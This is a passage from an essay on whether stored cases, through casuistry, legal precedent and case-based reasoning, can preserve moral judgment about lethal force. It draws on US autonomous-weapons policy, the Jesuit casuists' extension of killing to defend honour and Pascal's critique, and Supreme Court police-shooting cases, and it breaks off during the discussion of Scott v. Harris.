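# Casuistry, precedent and case-based machines as ways to preserve moral judgment about lethal force

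## What would it mean to store moral judgment about killing in cases?

Some decisions to kill are hard to govern by general rules, and one old answer is to reason from cases that people have already judged. Casuistry, the moral tradition that Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived in the 1980s, settles a doubtful case by comparing it with cases whose verdict is clear. Courts reason in a related way from precedent, past decisions that guide or bind later ones on similar facts. In computer science, case-based reasoning systems retrieve similar past cases and adapt their solutions to a new problem. All three methods need a case library, a stored collection of judged cases with their facts, verdicts and, usually, reasons. It is an open question whether such a library can hold moral judgment by itself or only help people who already have it.

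A soldier is guarding a road checkpoint at dusk. A car comes toward him at about 50 kilometres an hour and does not slow at the warning sign. At that speed it covers 100 metres in roughly seven seconds. His orders allow him to fire on a vehicle whose driver shows hostile intent, but he has to judge whether this driver does. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or he may have missed the sign, have bad brakes, or have heard a warning shot and sped up because he thought he was being attacked.

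The soldier's commander could write a tighter rule, such as to fire on any car that passes a marked line 50 metres out after two warnings. This rule is attractive because a soldier can apply it with little judgment. But it requires him to kill the family with the bad brakes, and it lets through a bomber who drives up slowly and stops at the barrier. The commander can add exceptions (unless the driver is braking, unless children are visible), but someone has to interpret each one in the few seconds available, deciding, for example, how much slowing down counts as braking.

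Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three further duties under the law of war. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these rules as binding custom.

- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
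- Precautions: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

At the checkpoint, distinction depends on who is in the car, which the soldier cannot see. The seven seconds limit what is feasible. The treaty has no scale for "excessive", so nobody can look up how many bystanders' lives a given military gain would justify.

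### Practical wisdom

At this point the soldier needs what Aristotle, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, called *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. It is the trained ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. Aristotle distinguished it from scientific knowledge, which concerns things that cannot be otherwise and can be taught by demonstration. He also distinguished it from craft, because a builder's work aims at a separate product, the house, while acting well produces nothing beyond the action itself.

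Aristotle argued that practical wisdom concerns particulars because it leads to action, and every action takes place in a particular situation. A person who knows only general truths therefore does not know what to do. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Aristotle wanted people to have both kinds of knowledge, but if they could have only one, he preferred knowledge of particulars.

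Practical wisdom therefore requires experience. Aristotle observed that young people become good at geometry but do not seem to become practically wise, because particulars grow familiar only with time. He compared the last step in practical reasoning to the kind of perception by which a person sees that the figure in front of him is a triangle.

In Book VI of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle advised his readers to heed the unproved sayings of experienced people as much as proofs, because experience has given such people an eye for what is right. So a listener can gain from a wise person's verdicts even without proof, and a library of verdicts might offer the same help. But good verdicts come from an ability to see what is right, and Aristotle did not claim that hearing them was enough to acquire that ability. He also held that practical wisdom requires good character, and he called a person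 who is quick at finding means to bad ends merely clever.

### Why judgment has to come early

A soldier can look at the car, but the designer of a weapon or a targeting aid has to specify what it will do before the situation arises. American policy, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". People do all their judging before such a weapon strikes, when they design it, test it and decide to switch it on in a certain place at a certain hour. A targeting aid that only recommends targets raises a milder form of the problem. An officer still decides, but the designers chose months earlier which features of the scene would appear on his screen. Partly for reasons like this, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think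 tank CSIS, makes a case for treating a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also set a date of 4 December 2026 for directing the armed services on career fields in robotics. The Pentagon is therefore now shaping the jobs in which people will or will not practise decisions about force.

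The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that soldiers may lose moral skill, or never gain it, if machines take over decisions about force. She calls this moral deskilling, and discusses it in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and more generally in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Her argument starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire moral skill by repeatedly making real decisions and learning from the results. She compares this with skilled trades, where machines took over the work and with it the practice that had trained the workers. Moral deskilling would also weaken human supervision of machines, since an officer who is supposed to overrule a bad recommendation has to recognise it as bad.

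Vallor presented deskilling as a risk and allowed that well-designed technology could instead improve moral skill. Aristotle raises a small difficulty for her, because he remarked in Book VI that practical wisdom, unlike other reasoned states, cannot be forgotten. If he was right, a veteran who hands his decisions to a machine keeps his practical wisdom, and the worry is then about recruits, who might never develop it. Whether moral skill fades, and how quickly, is an empirical question.

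### The American rule on human judgment

The main American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The version of 25 January 2023 requires designers of these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, 2023).

According to a 2018 government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Human judgment here means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a decision that the use will comply with the law of war. It does not require manual control, so the directive permits weapons that choose their own targets.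 Senior officials must approve the systems it covers before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating the 2012 wording and leaving its ambiguity in place.

Officials sometimes describe the policy in stricter terms. In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That seems to conflict with the directive, which also has categories for weapons with a human "on the loop" and with the human out of the loop. An operator selects the targets for a "human in the loop" weapon, but watches a "human on the loop" weapon and can stop an attack.

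The rule was under revision through 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In early December it was unclear whether the department had met the early September deadline, and the 2023 version was the latest that could be confirmed. By law the secretary must notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but the committees could be notified without a public announcement.

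The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Legislative text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) uses the same phrase and adds a duty to monitor deployed weapons consistently. The verb "exercise" matters because a designer can satisfy the directive by building a weapon that allows people to use judgment, while the Senate wording would require the department to make sure they use it. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

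Military planning is moving toward a smaller human role in each strike. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unreleased targeting doctrine of April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Its drafters called for unambiguous ethical guidelines on such systems but did not supply any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing agency of Congress. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

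### What a library might hold

The policy leaves room for judgment without specifying where a commander should get it. One source could be a library of judged cases. Suppose it contains a review board's ruling on an earlier shooting at the same checkpoint. A van had passed an unlit sign at dusk, and a soldier fired from 40 metres away and killed the driver, a baker on his way home. The board found the shooting wrong because the driver had no fair chance to understand the order to stop.

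The library can hold at least some of the facts of this case. Whoever writes the record will probably include the light, the distance and the speed, but may leave out that a car bomb had killed two of the soldier's friends that morning. Later readers would then be unable to take those deaths into account.

It can also hold the verdict, a single word. The verdict is of little use by itself, because the baker's case shares some features with almost every other checkpoint shooting, including the justified ones.

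The board's reasons connect the two by showing a reader that the unlit sign mattered and the colour of the van did not. But the reasons contain phrases such as "fair chance", which a reader has to interpret much as the soldier had to interpret "hostile intent".

Anyone using stored cases still needs the skill of knowing which case applies. Tonight the sign is lit, but the words on it are in a language that many local drivers cannot read. The new case differs from the baker's in its lighting but resembles it because of the language. Someone must judge whether the earlier case is relevant to this one, and in which respects. A library can record relevance judgments that people made in the past, but it is much less clear that a large enough stock of them would amount to the ability to make the next one.

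One view, the storage view, holds that a good enough case library keeps practical wisdom available even after people stop practising it. Its defenders can grant that experienced people had to judge the original cases. They claim that once those judgments are well recorded, a newcomer or a machine can draw sound guidance from them, even about situations that the library's makers never met. To support this claim, they need to show that people can write down the skill of finding the relevant case, or that a program can acquire it from the stored cases.

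On the practice view, a case library gives good guidance only while practitioners keep exercising judgment with it. Practitioners here are people who make, review or advise on real decisions to use lethal force. Someone who holds this view can consider libraries valuable, even indispensable for training, and accept that a machine may retrieve the cases. But they think the guidance will go wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing, if no practitioner is choosing among the precedents and correcting the collection.

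A thought experiment illustrates the disagreement. An army compiles an excellent library of cases, then stops making decisions about lethal force itself for thirty years, while weapons, enemies and cities change. A new kind of car then approaches a checkpoint. On the storage view, the library can still provide good guidance about what to do, but on the practice view, nobody is left who could tell whether that guidance is good.

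## How does casuistry argue from a clear case to a doubtful one?

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin came to casuistry through their work for a National Commission that Congress set up in 1974 to recommend ethical rules for research on human subjects. Two years earlier, newspapers had revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis. Jonsen, a former Jesuit who taught medical ethics, was one of the commission's eleven members, and Toulmin, a philosopher, was a consultant. The commissioners had to decide, for example, when researchers may experiment on children or prisoners.

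In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin reported that the commissioners largely agreed on what to recommend about particular kinds of research but disagreed about which principles supported the recommendations. Gaffney's 1990 review of the book, *Principles, First or Last?*, says that the members apparently grouped similar cases together and tended to agree on how to deal with them, though for widely different reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin inferred that moral knowledge is mainly a grasp of clear cases. On their account, even a small child can recognise a typical example of cruelty or unfairness without any theory of what makes it wrong.

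Gaffney complained that Jonsen and Toulmin seemed sure the commissioners' verdicts were correct but gave readers no reason to share their confidence. Agreement among people with different theories is some evidence that a verdict is correct, but it is strongest when they reach it independently, and the commissioners had deliberated together for years.

The story also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to store verdicts, because reviewers who agree about one case may disagree about which of its features should guide the next. Suppose eleven reviewers agree that the soldier was wrong to shoot the baker at the unlit sign. Some think so because the baker could not have understood the order to stop, and others because the soldier had time to fire at the tyres. The library can record the verdict they share. Then another soldier kills a driver who has passed a well-lit sign in his own language,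 and this soldier also had time to fire at the tyres. Reviewers who cared about the sign will clear the second soldier, while those who cared about the tyres will not.

### The method of *The Abuse of Casuistry*

Jonsen and Toulmin found a similar way of working among the Catholic theologians and confessors of about 1550 to 1650. These casuists solved a great many cases but never explained their method, as Tallmon (2001) points out in *Casuistry*, so Jonsen and Toulmin had to reconstruct it. They define casuistry as analyzing moral issues through paradigms and analogies to reach expert opinions about a person's obligations. The experts frame these obligations in maxims that are "general but not universal or invariable", since a maxim holds with certainty only in typical conditions.

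A casuist begins with a paradigm case, whose verdict almost everyone accepts, and compares it with a series of cases that differ from it more and more. At the checkpoint, the paradigm might be a driver who shoots at the soldier through his windscreen. The next cases might be a driver who steers straight at the barrier, then one who ignores two warnings, and then the family with the bad brakes. The soldier is permitted to fire at the gunman, and the casuist asks how closely each of the other drivers resembles the gunman.

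James Keenan's *The Return of Casuistry* (1996) describes how theologians came to accept maritime insurance. For centuries they had read a papal ruling of 1237 as a ban on it. By the early sixteenth century merchants could not send ships to the Indies without insurance, and they asked John Mair and other theologians in Paris to reconsider the ban. Everyone already accepted that a ship's captain could take responsibility for delivering a cargo. The theologians decided that an insurer who guaranteed the cargo's value was doing nothing different. The argument looks sound, but the merchants who asked for the review wanted the rule loosened.

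The casuist next looks for maxims, short moral sayings that apply to a type of case. "Force may be repelled by force" applies to the gunman. In a hard case, several maxims usually conflict, and at the checkpoint a casuist would also have to consider the maxim that nobody may kill the innocent. The weight of each maxim depends on the circumstances, so the casuist does not rank them in a fixed order.

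Casuists identified the circumstances by asking who did what, where, when, why, how and by what means. In Keenan's account, medieval confessors had used such questions mainly to classify a sin. Sixteenth-century Jesuit confessors used them to understand the person confessing, and went into so much detail that the old manuals no longer helped. Jerome Nadal, an early Jesuit leader, recommended that confessors study cases for an hour a day.

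Casuists also graded their opinions by probability. They called an opinion probable if it had good arguments or respected authors behind it, so two opposite opinions could both be probable. From the late sixteenth century many of them accepted probabilism, the doctrine that a person may act on a probable opinion even when the opposite one is more probable. This protected penitents from confessors who insisted on the strictest view of every doubtful question. It also gave a good deal of power to any respected author willing to publish a lenient opinion.

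A casuist builds a cumulative argument from considerations that each give the answer some support, rather than deducing it from one starting point. In a passage that Tallmon quotes, Jonsen and Toulmin compare these considerations to the strands of a rope, whereas a chain of deductions would fail with its weakest link. The casuist must then resolve the case by telling a particular person what he may do in his situation and on what conditions.

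This differs from the casuistry that Catholic seminaries taught from the eighteenth century to the 1960s. Keenan calls the later kind geometric, because its practitioners took a principle as the standard and deduced the answer to each case from it. Gaffney used a similar contrast to criticise Jonsen and Toulmin. Casuistry is traditionally defined as applying general rules to particular cases, but on the commission the principles emerged only after the cases. He also thought the method suited small questions better than large ones. A doctor can compare one dying patient with another, but a legislator reorganising a health service has no set of closely similar cases to consult. The same limit would apply to a defence minister deciding whether to buy a new type of weapon.

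### Morphology, taxonomy and kinetics

*The Abuse of Casuistry* was mainly a history. Three years later, Jonsen described the method again for hospital ethicists and divided it into three tasks, which Tallmon explains in detail.

Jonsen borrowed the word morphology from biology, where it means the study of form. The casuist breaks the case down into its structure, a few conflicting maxims at the centre and the circumstances around them. For hospital cases, Jonsen supplied four topics: the medical facts, the patient's preferences, the patient's quality of life, and the social and economic context. Each topic leads to further questions. An ethicist who asks what the patient wants must also ask whether the patient understands the choice and whether anyone is pressuring him. Someone reviewing a shooting would need other topics, perhaps the threat, the alternatives to firing, the bystanders and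 the soldier's orders.

In taxonomy, the casuist lines the case up with others, starting from the paradigm. Jonsen's example is the withdrawal of life support. Almost nobody disputes that doctors have no duty to treat a patient whose brain is dead. Patients in a persistent vegetative state come next in the line, and after them patients with diminished mental capacity, about whom people disagree much more. A doubtful case can also lie between two paradigms. Keenan discusses a man with HIV who applies to join a religious order. He compares the applicant with candidates who must pass an ordinary medical examination, which is acceptable, and with teachers whom a poor school district wants to test to save money, which is not.

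Jonsen used "kinetics", a term from physics, for the way certainty moves along a line of cases. He compared the paradigm to a moving billiard ball that strikes a stationary one. If the nearest doubtful case resembles the paradigm closely enough, some of people's confidence in the paradigm passes to it. He also allowed unusual circumstances to turn a marginal case into a new paradigm. This lets casuistry deal with new diseases and new weapons, but it also means that a case at the far end of one line can become the start of another.

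The three tasks do not specify which resemblances matter. Tallmon writes that "ascribing relevance, per se, is an act of phronesis", or practical wisdom. If he is right, a written method can direct a casuist's attention but cannot replace his judgment. This is Tallmon's interpretation of Jonsen, not a tested finding, and John Arras, Tom Tomlinson and Kevin Wildes have asked harder questions about where judgments of relevance come from.

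### The insulted gentleman

Jonsen and Toulmin examined a line of cases about killing that they called the case of the insulted gentleman. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, a nobleman or officer who let someone slap him lost standing, and sometimes his position at court or in the army. Confessors had to tell such men whether they were allowed to defend their honour with a sword.

Much of what people remember about the casuists' answers comes from an opponent, the mathematician Blaise Pascal. He published the *Provincial Letters* in 1656 and 1657 to defend the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement at odds with the Jesuits. In *Letter VII* a fictional monk proudly recites Jesuit opinions on homicide to an increasingly alarmed visitor. The Jesuits accused Pascal of misquotation, and in places the dispute matters. The steps from self-defence to honour also follow the order of the argument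 more than the order in which the casuists reached their opinions, which was less neat.

The line of cases starts with a man whose attacker is trying to kill him. The Flemish Jesuit Lessius goes through killing as a series of questions in *De Iustitia et Iure*, a treatise on justice first published in 1605. He asks, for example, whether one may kill sinners, a tyrant or oneself, and the eighth question is whether a man may kill another to defend his own life. The usual answer was yes, on the maxim that force may be repelled by force. Theologians added a limit called the moderation of blameless defence. According to an article in Chronicles, an American opinion magazine, the limit allows lethal means to protect one's life against an unjust aggressor, who must be attacking at that moment.

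The casuists extended the permission to kill from defending life to defending property. Peter Hurtado held that every man has a right to defend his property, even at the cost of his enemy's life. Juan Azor applied this to a thief who is fleeing and threatens no further violence. They set a minimum value for the goods, and Reginald and Tanner required an article "of great value in the estimation of a judicious man". Pascal's visitor asks where to find a judicious man, and the monk answers that Luis de Molina has fixed the price at six or seven ducats.

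Casuists next argued by analogy from defending property to defending honour. Azor asked whether a man of honour may kill someone who is about to slap him or strike him with a stick. He recorded the objection that a neighbour's life is more precious than one's honour, but thought it probable that the killing was permitted if there was no other way to stop the blow, because otherwise insolent men could humiliate innocent ones whenever they liked. Peter Navarre went further and claimed that casuists universally agreed one could kill a man to prevent an affront.

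In these cases the blow has not yet landed. Lessius considered a man who has already received it, and held that he may strike back at once with his sword if he means to avert disgrace and not to take revenge. Reginald said much the same of a soldier. Their maxim was that a man may preserve his honour though he may not return evil for evil. Henriquez then allowed the gentleman to chase and kill an attacker who ran away. He argued that it is as lawful to pursue a thief who has stolen our honour as one who has stolen our goods, since a man can recover either.

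Once casuists counted honour as something an enemy could steal, an attack no longer had to be physical to justify killing. Baldelle allowed a man to kill someone who called him a liar, if nothing else would silence him. Lessius and Hereau, discussing slander, reasoned that since one may kill to defend life, and honour is dearer than life, one may also kill to defend honour. According to the modern authors they cited, this held even when the slanderer was telling the truth, provided that the crime he alleged was secret and he could not prove it in court. Lessius also included insulting gestures among the attacks on honour that a man could reasonably answer.

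Some casuists applied these arguments to the clergy. Father Lamy held that a monk may kill a man who threatens to publish the scandals of his order. Caramuel added that a priest sometimes has a duty to kill a slanderer, and asked whether Jesuits could therefore kill Jansenists. He decided that they could not, because in his view Jansenists could no more harm the Jesuits' reputation than an owl could darken the sun.

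Casuists also extended the argument to other cases. Layman permitted a soldier or courtier to accept a duel if he would otherwise lose his honour or his fortune. Sanchez allowed him to issue the challenge, and advised killing the enemy privately where possible, since this spared the enemy the sin of duelling. A duel fits the original permission badly because, as Chronicles points out, the fighters have agreed to meet, so neither is an aggressor against an unwilling victim. Tanner and Emanuel Sa would have let an innocent man kill false witnesses and a corrupt judge. Even Lessius, whom Pascal treats as a chief offender, disagreed with them on that point.

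The broadest maxim appears in Pascal's *Letter XIV, to the Reverend Fathers, the Jesuits*. Hereau, following Lessius, taught that the right of self-defence covers whatever is necessary to protect ourselves "from all injury". Pascal also quotes Lessius on whether a man may kill for an apple. Lessius says he may not, because an apple is worth too little. But if losing it would be dishonourable, he may kill the thief if necessary. Two restrained opinions can thus combine into an unrestrained one. Killing over property was limited by the property's price, and killing over honour by the importance of honour, but a proud man can feel dishonoured by the loss of anything.

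### Pascal's attack and the papal condemnations

In one of his several charges, in *Letter VII*, Pascal ridiculed a technique that the monk calls directing the intention. A gentleman turns his mind from revenge to the defence of his honour, then does what he had meant to do all along. Pascal's visitor replies that the man who dies feels only the direction of the blow. This is a strong objection to the technique, but not to the underlying idea that intention matters. Most people think it matters whether a soldier fires to stop an attack or to punish the driver. The casuists' mistake was to let a change of thought permit the act when nothing else about the case had changed.

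Pascal's second charge was about gradual change. In *Letter XIII, to the Reverend Fathers of the Society of Jesus*, he traced the opinion that a man may kill for a slap through three versions. Lessius held that it was probable in theory but "ought not to be easily permitted" in practice, because people might act from hatred or commit too many murders. Antonio Escobar, who compiled a popular digest of Jesuit opinions, reported that others thought the practice safe if a man avoided those dangers. In 1644 the Jesuits of Caen taught the permission without distinguishing theory from practice. Escobar, either by then or later, argued against the distinction, saying he could not see how an action could be lawful in theory and unlawful in practice. Pascal wrote that people would have been horrified to meet the finished doctrine all at once, but that "slow imperceptible progress" had accustomed them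 to it.

The Jesuits replied that Lessius had condemned the practice. Pascal cited paragraph numbers to show that the condemnation they quoted came from a later passage about slander, and that Lessius had expressed only the milder reservation about the slap. If his references are accurate, he was right on this point. But *Letter VII* omits the reservation when it first quotes Lessius on the slap, so the Jesuits had some reason to complain. They also objected that Pascal had cut Molina's reminder to observe the moderation of a just defence. Pascal answered that Escobar had left it out too. That does little to show that Pascal quoted Molina fairly, but it does show how the condition got lost, since anyone who learned Molina's opinion from Escobar's digest would have seen the price without the reminder.

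In *Letter XIV* Pascal attacked the first extension. He argued that although self-defence is lawful, it does not follow that killing is lawful whenever defence requires it. He began from the general principle that no private person has a right to take another's life, and then turned to judged cases. Exodus and the Twelve Tables of early Rome forbade killing a thief in daylight unless he defended himself with weapons. A later Roman law forbade it even at night if the thief put nobody's life in danger. The jurist Cujas allowed a man to drive off someone who threatened to strike him, but not to kill him. Lessius had distinguished the passage in Exodus, saying that a court would punish the killer but that his conscience was clear.

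The popes condemned many of these opinions within a generation. *Denzinger EN 1980*, part of a standard collection of Catholic doctrinal texts, lists them in English. On 24 September 1665, under Alexander VII, Rome rejected the claims that a knight may accept a duel to avoid looking like a coward, that a cleric may kill a slanderer who threatens his order, and that an innocent man may kill a false accuser, false witnesses or an unjust judge. On 4 March 1679, under Innocent XI, the Holy Office condemned 65 propositions as at least scandalous and pernicious in practice. They included killing to prevent a slander, killing a man who slaps someone and runs away, and killing a thief to save a single gold piece. By then the permission to defend property had been extended to property that people only hoped to have. One condemned proposition allowed an heir to use lethal force against someone who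 unjustly kept him from his inheritance, and allowed the same to a man with a right to "a chair or a benefice".

These decrees give verdicts with almost no reasons. A confessor who read them learned that he could not let a man kill over one gold piece, but not whether fifty would make a difference. The popes also rejected rules by which opinions gained authority. In 1665 they rejected the claim that a recent author's opinion counts as probable so long as Rome has not rejected it, and in 1679 the claim that anyone who relies on even a slight probability acts prudently. Rejecting these rules was perhaps more useful than rejecting individual opinions, because it made the next bad opinion harder to establish.

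### Did the method fail, or the people who used it?

Jonsen and Toulmin treat the insulted gentleman as an example of bad casuistry that criticism corrected. They blame how some casuists argued rather than the method of arguing from cases. Gaffney found their treatment of Pascal inconsistent, because they first suggest that he may have been attacking only bad casuistry, sometimes from inside the tradition, and later say that he rejected all of it. *Letter XIV* partly supports the first reading, since Pascal relies there on Exodus, Roman law and Cujas much as a casuist would. But he also relies on a general prohibition of private killing, so the correction owed something to principles, which Jonsen and Toulmin wanted to make secondary.

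One way to test the method is to compare each extension with the paradigm and not with its neighbour.

| Situation | Is the gentleman's life in danger? | Is the attack still going on? | Does the other man use force against him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man tries to kill him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief runs off with his horse | No | Only the loss of the horse | No |
| A man is about to slap him | No | It is about to begin | Yes |
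| A man has slapped him and run away | No | No | No longer |
| A man spreads a damaging story about him | No | Yes | No |

Each situation in the table resembles another. The man who runs away after the slap is like the thief who runs off with the horse, and the slanderer is like a thief of honour. But the original killing was acceptable because life was in danger, and that danger is already missing from the first extension. Pascal's image of slow progress fits the way the permission to kill for a slap moved from theory into practice. It fits the move from defending life to defending property less well, because that was a large step.

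The step from killing in defence of life to killing in defence of goods may have looked small because there was a case in between. Exodus excuses a householder who kills a burglar at night, and a common explanation is that in the dark he cannot tell whether the burglar has come to kill him. A casuist who remembers the verdict but forgets this reason will think Exodus excuses killing to protect goods. The casuists could have avoided this mistake, because blameless defence was one of their own limits and Azor had recorded the objection about the value of a neighbour's life, so to this extent the fault lay with them rather than with their method.

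The method is partly to blame, however. It has no rule for deciding when a resemblance is too weak, and probabilism allowed a lenient opinion to stand once a few respected authors had backed it. Those authors were not independent, since Escobar quoted Lessius and Henriquez, Hereau took his broadest maxim from Lessius, and Lessius cited Navarre and Henriquez. A cumulative argument is strong if its parts are independent, but a reader who counted names would have mistaken copies of one opinion for several opinions.

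The casuists also had constant practice in hearing confessions, advising gentlemen and studying cases, yet some of them concluded that a man could kill for an insult. Regular judgment about real cases did not protect them, which is a problem for at least a simple version of the practice view. Their kind of practice may have made things worse, because they often heard from men who wanted permission to kill and never from the victims. Pascal's monk also admits that strict confessors would have had to turn away almost all gentlemen, and that his order relaxed its demands to keep them.

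Criticism did correct the practice, as Jonsen and Toulmin hold, but slowly, and it came largely from other people. The University of Paris protested in the 1640s, the king put Hereau under arrest, and the University of Louvain censured Lamy in 1649. Pascal criticised the practice in 1656, and the decree against killing for a slap came in 1679, 74 years after Lessius first published his treatise. Honour still figures in the ethics of killing. *Defending Honor and Beyond* (2018) examines the philosopher Helen Frowe's argument that some seemingly futile acts of self-defence are justified because they defend the victim's honour. Her argument concerns a victim who resists an attack, which is very different from a gentleman chasing a man down the street over a slap.

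An army's case library could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that in its first case, reviewers approve of firing on a car whose driver is shooting. They later approve of firing on a car that speeds at the barrier, because a car can be a weapon too. Then they approve of firing on a car that ignores a warning, because the speeding driver had also ignored one, and eventually on a parked car whose driver is watching the checkpoint and talking on his phone. If each case differs from the one before in a single feature out of ten, the tenth new case may share none of those features with the first. A user who looks up only the most similar earlier case will find a close precedent for firing at every step.

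The makers of a library can guard against some of this by requiring users to compare each new case with the paradigm as well as the latest entry. They can also mark verdicts that merely repeat an earlier one, and keep the conditions and dissenting opinions attached to each verdict so that nobody adopts Molina's price without his warning. But somebody still has to notice when the newest entry is wrong even though it follows from the others. Pascal relied on readers who had not grown up with Escobar's digest and would be horrified by its conclusions. Recruits who had learned about lethal force only from the library might see nothing wrong with shooting the man on the phone.

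## How do courts use precedent to judge a police shooting?

In the United States, a federal statute called Section 1983 lets the family of someone killed by a police officer sue the officer for violating the Constitution. The court therefore hears both sides, whereas confessors heard only from the men who wanted to kill. Judges publish many of their decisions with the facts and reasons, and higher courts can correct them. Over four decades, they have built up a large public collection of decisions on lethal force, many of which are binding, unlike those in Escobar's digest.

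### Following, distinguishing and overruling

Lawyers separate a court's holding from everything else in its opinion. The holding is the rule the court needed to reach its result, given the facts it treated as important. Suppose a judge clears a soldier who fired on a car at a lit sign, and adds that a soldier may never fire at a bus. The remark about buses is not part of the holding, so later judges may ignore it.

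A court's holding binds the courts below it and can persuade others. Supreme Court decisions on federal law bind every American court. The federal courts of appeals sit below the Supreme Court, and most of them cover a group of states called a circuit. A Fifth Circuit decision binds federal trial judges in Texas and later three-judge panels of the Fifth Circuit itself. A judge in Ohio may adopt its reasoning if she finds it convincing, but she doesn't have to.

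Judges follow a precedent when they apply its rule because the new case is similar in the respects that matter. They distinguish it when they find a difference that matters and decide the new case another way, leaving the old decision in place. Overruling removes the old rule, and only the court that made it or a higher court can do that. Judges can also use distinguishing, which looks more modest than overruling, to narrow a precedent without admitting that they disagree with it.

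In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), Edward Levi, a law professor who later became attorney general, described how judges use precedent, which he called reasoning by example. The judge sees a similarity between an earlier case and the new one, states the rule that the earlier case stands for, and applies that rule to the new case. On Levi's account, to state the rule she has to decide which facts of the earlier case were important, and she may treat as irrelevant a fact that the earlier judge thought decisive.

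In one of his examples, from 1852, New York's highest court let a woman sue the dealer who had mislabelled a jar of poison, although her husband had bought it from somebody else. A seller was then usually liable only to his own customer, but the judges made an exception because poison is dangerous in itself. Later courts had to decide what else was like poison. By 1916 the same court had extended the exception to a car with a weak wooden wheel, and the exception had largely replaced the rule.

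The casuists moved in much the same gradual way from justifying killing in defence of life to justifying it in defence of honour. Levi thought courts had some protection against this kind of shift, because opposing lawyers present the judge with competing analogies. He still left the judge to choose between them, and researchers have since tried to capture that choice in formal models of precedent.

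### *Garner*, *Graham*, *Scott* and *Plumhoff*

On the night of 3 October 1974, two Memphis police officers answered a call about a prowler. One of them, Elton Hymon, went behind the house and saw Edward Garner, who was fifteen, run to a chain-link fence. Hymon shone a torch on him and was reasonably sure that he was unarmed. He called out "police, halt", and when Garner began to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. Tennessee law, like the old common law, let the police use any force they needed to stop a fleeing felon.

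In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), Justice Byron White's majority opinion held that the police may not use deadly force against a fleeing suspect unless they need it to prevent the escape and have probable cause (roughly, good reason based on facts) to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone. The U.S. Supreme Court gave two examples of such a suspect: one who threatens the officer with a weapon, and one who has probably committed a crime involving serious physical harm. It also required a warning where feasible, and held that breaking into a house at night does not automatically make an unarmed suspect dangerous. Three justices dissented, so the verdict was less secure than a casuist would like a paradigm case to be.

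Four years later the Court considered police use of force in general. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out, and a policeman who had been watching stopped the friend's car. Nothing had happened at the shop, but other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his explanation and threw him into a police car. He was left with a broken foot.

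In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must ask whether police force during a stop or arrest was objectively reasonable. Judges take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for split-second decisions. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or running away. The Court did not decide whether the officers had treated Graham reasonably, and sent that question back to the lower courts. *Graham* therefore lists considerations without reaching a verdict, unlike the popes' decisions for confessors, which stated verdicts with almost no reasons.

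*Scott v. Harris* (2007) began when a Georgia deputy tried to stop Victor Harris for speeding. Harris drove off, and police chased him for nearly ten miles, mostly on two-lane roads and at times above 85 miles per hour. Deputy Timothy Scott then rammed Harris's car from behind, and it left the road and overturned, paralysing Harris. His lawyers argued that *Garner* set conditions for any use of deadly force, and that Scott had not met them.

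The Court distinguished *Garner*. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the earlier case had merely applied the reasonableness test to one type of force in one situation, and had nothing to do with car chases. He said it had not created an "on/off switch" that triggered its conditions whenever an officer used deadly force. Scalia weighed the danger to Harris against the danger to bystanders, and gave weight to Harris's choice to flee.

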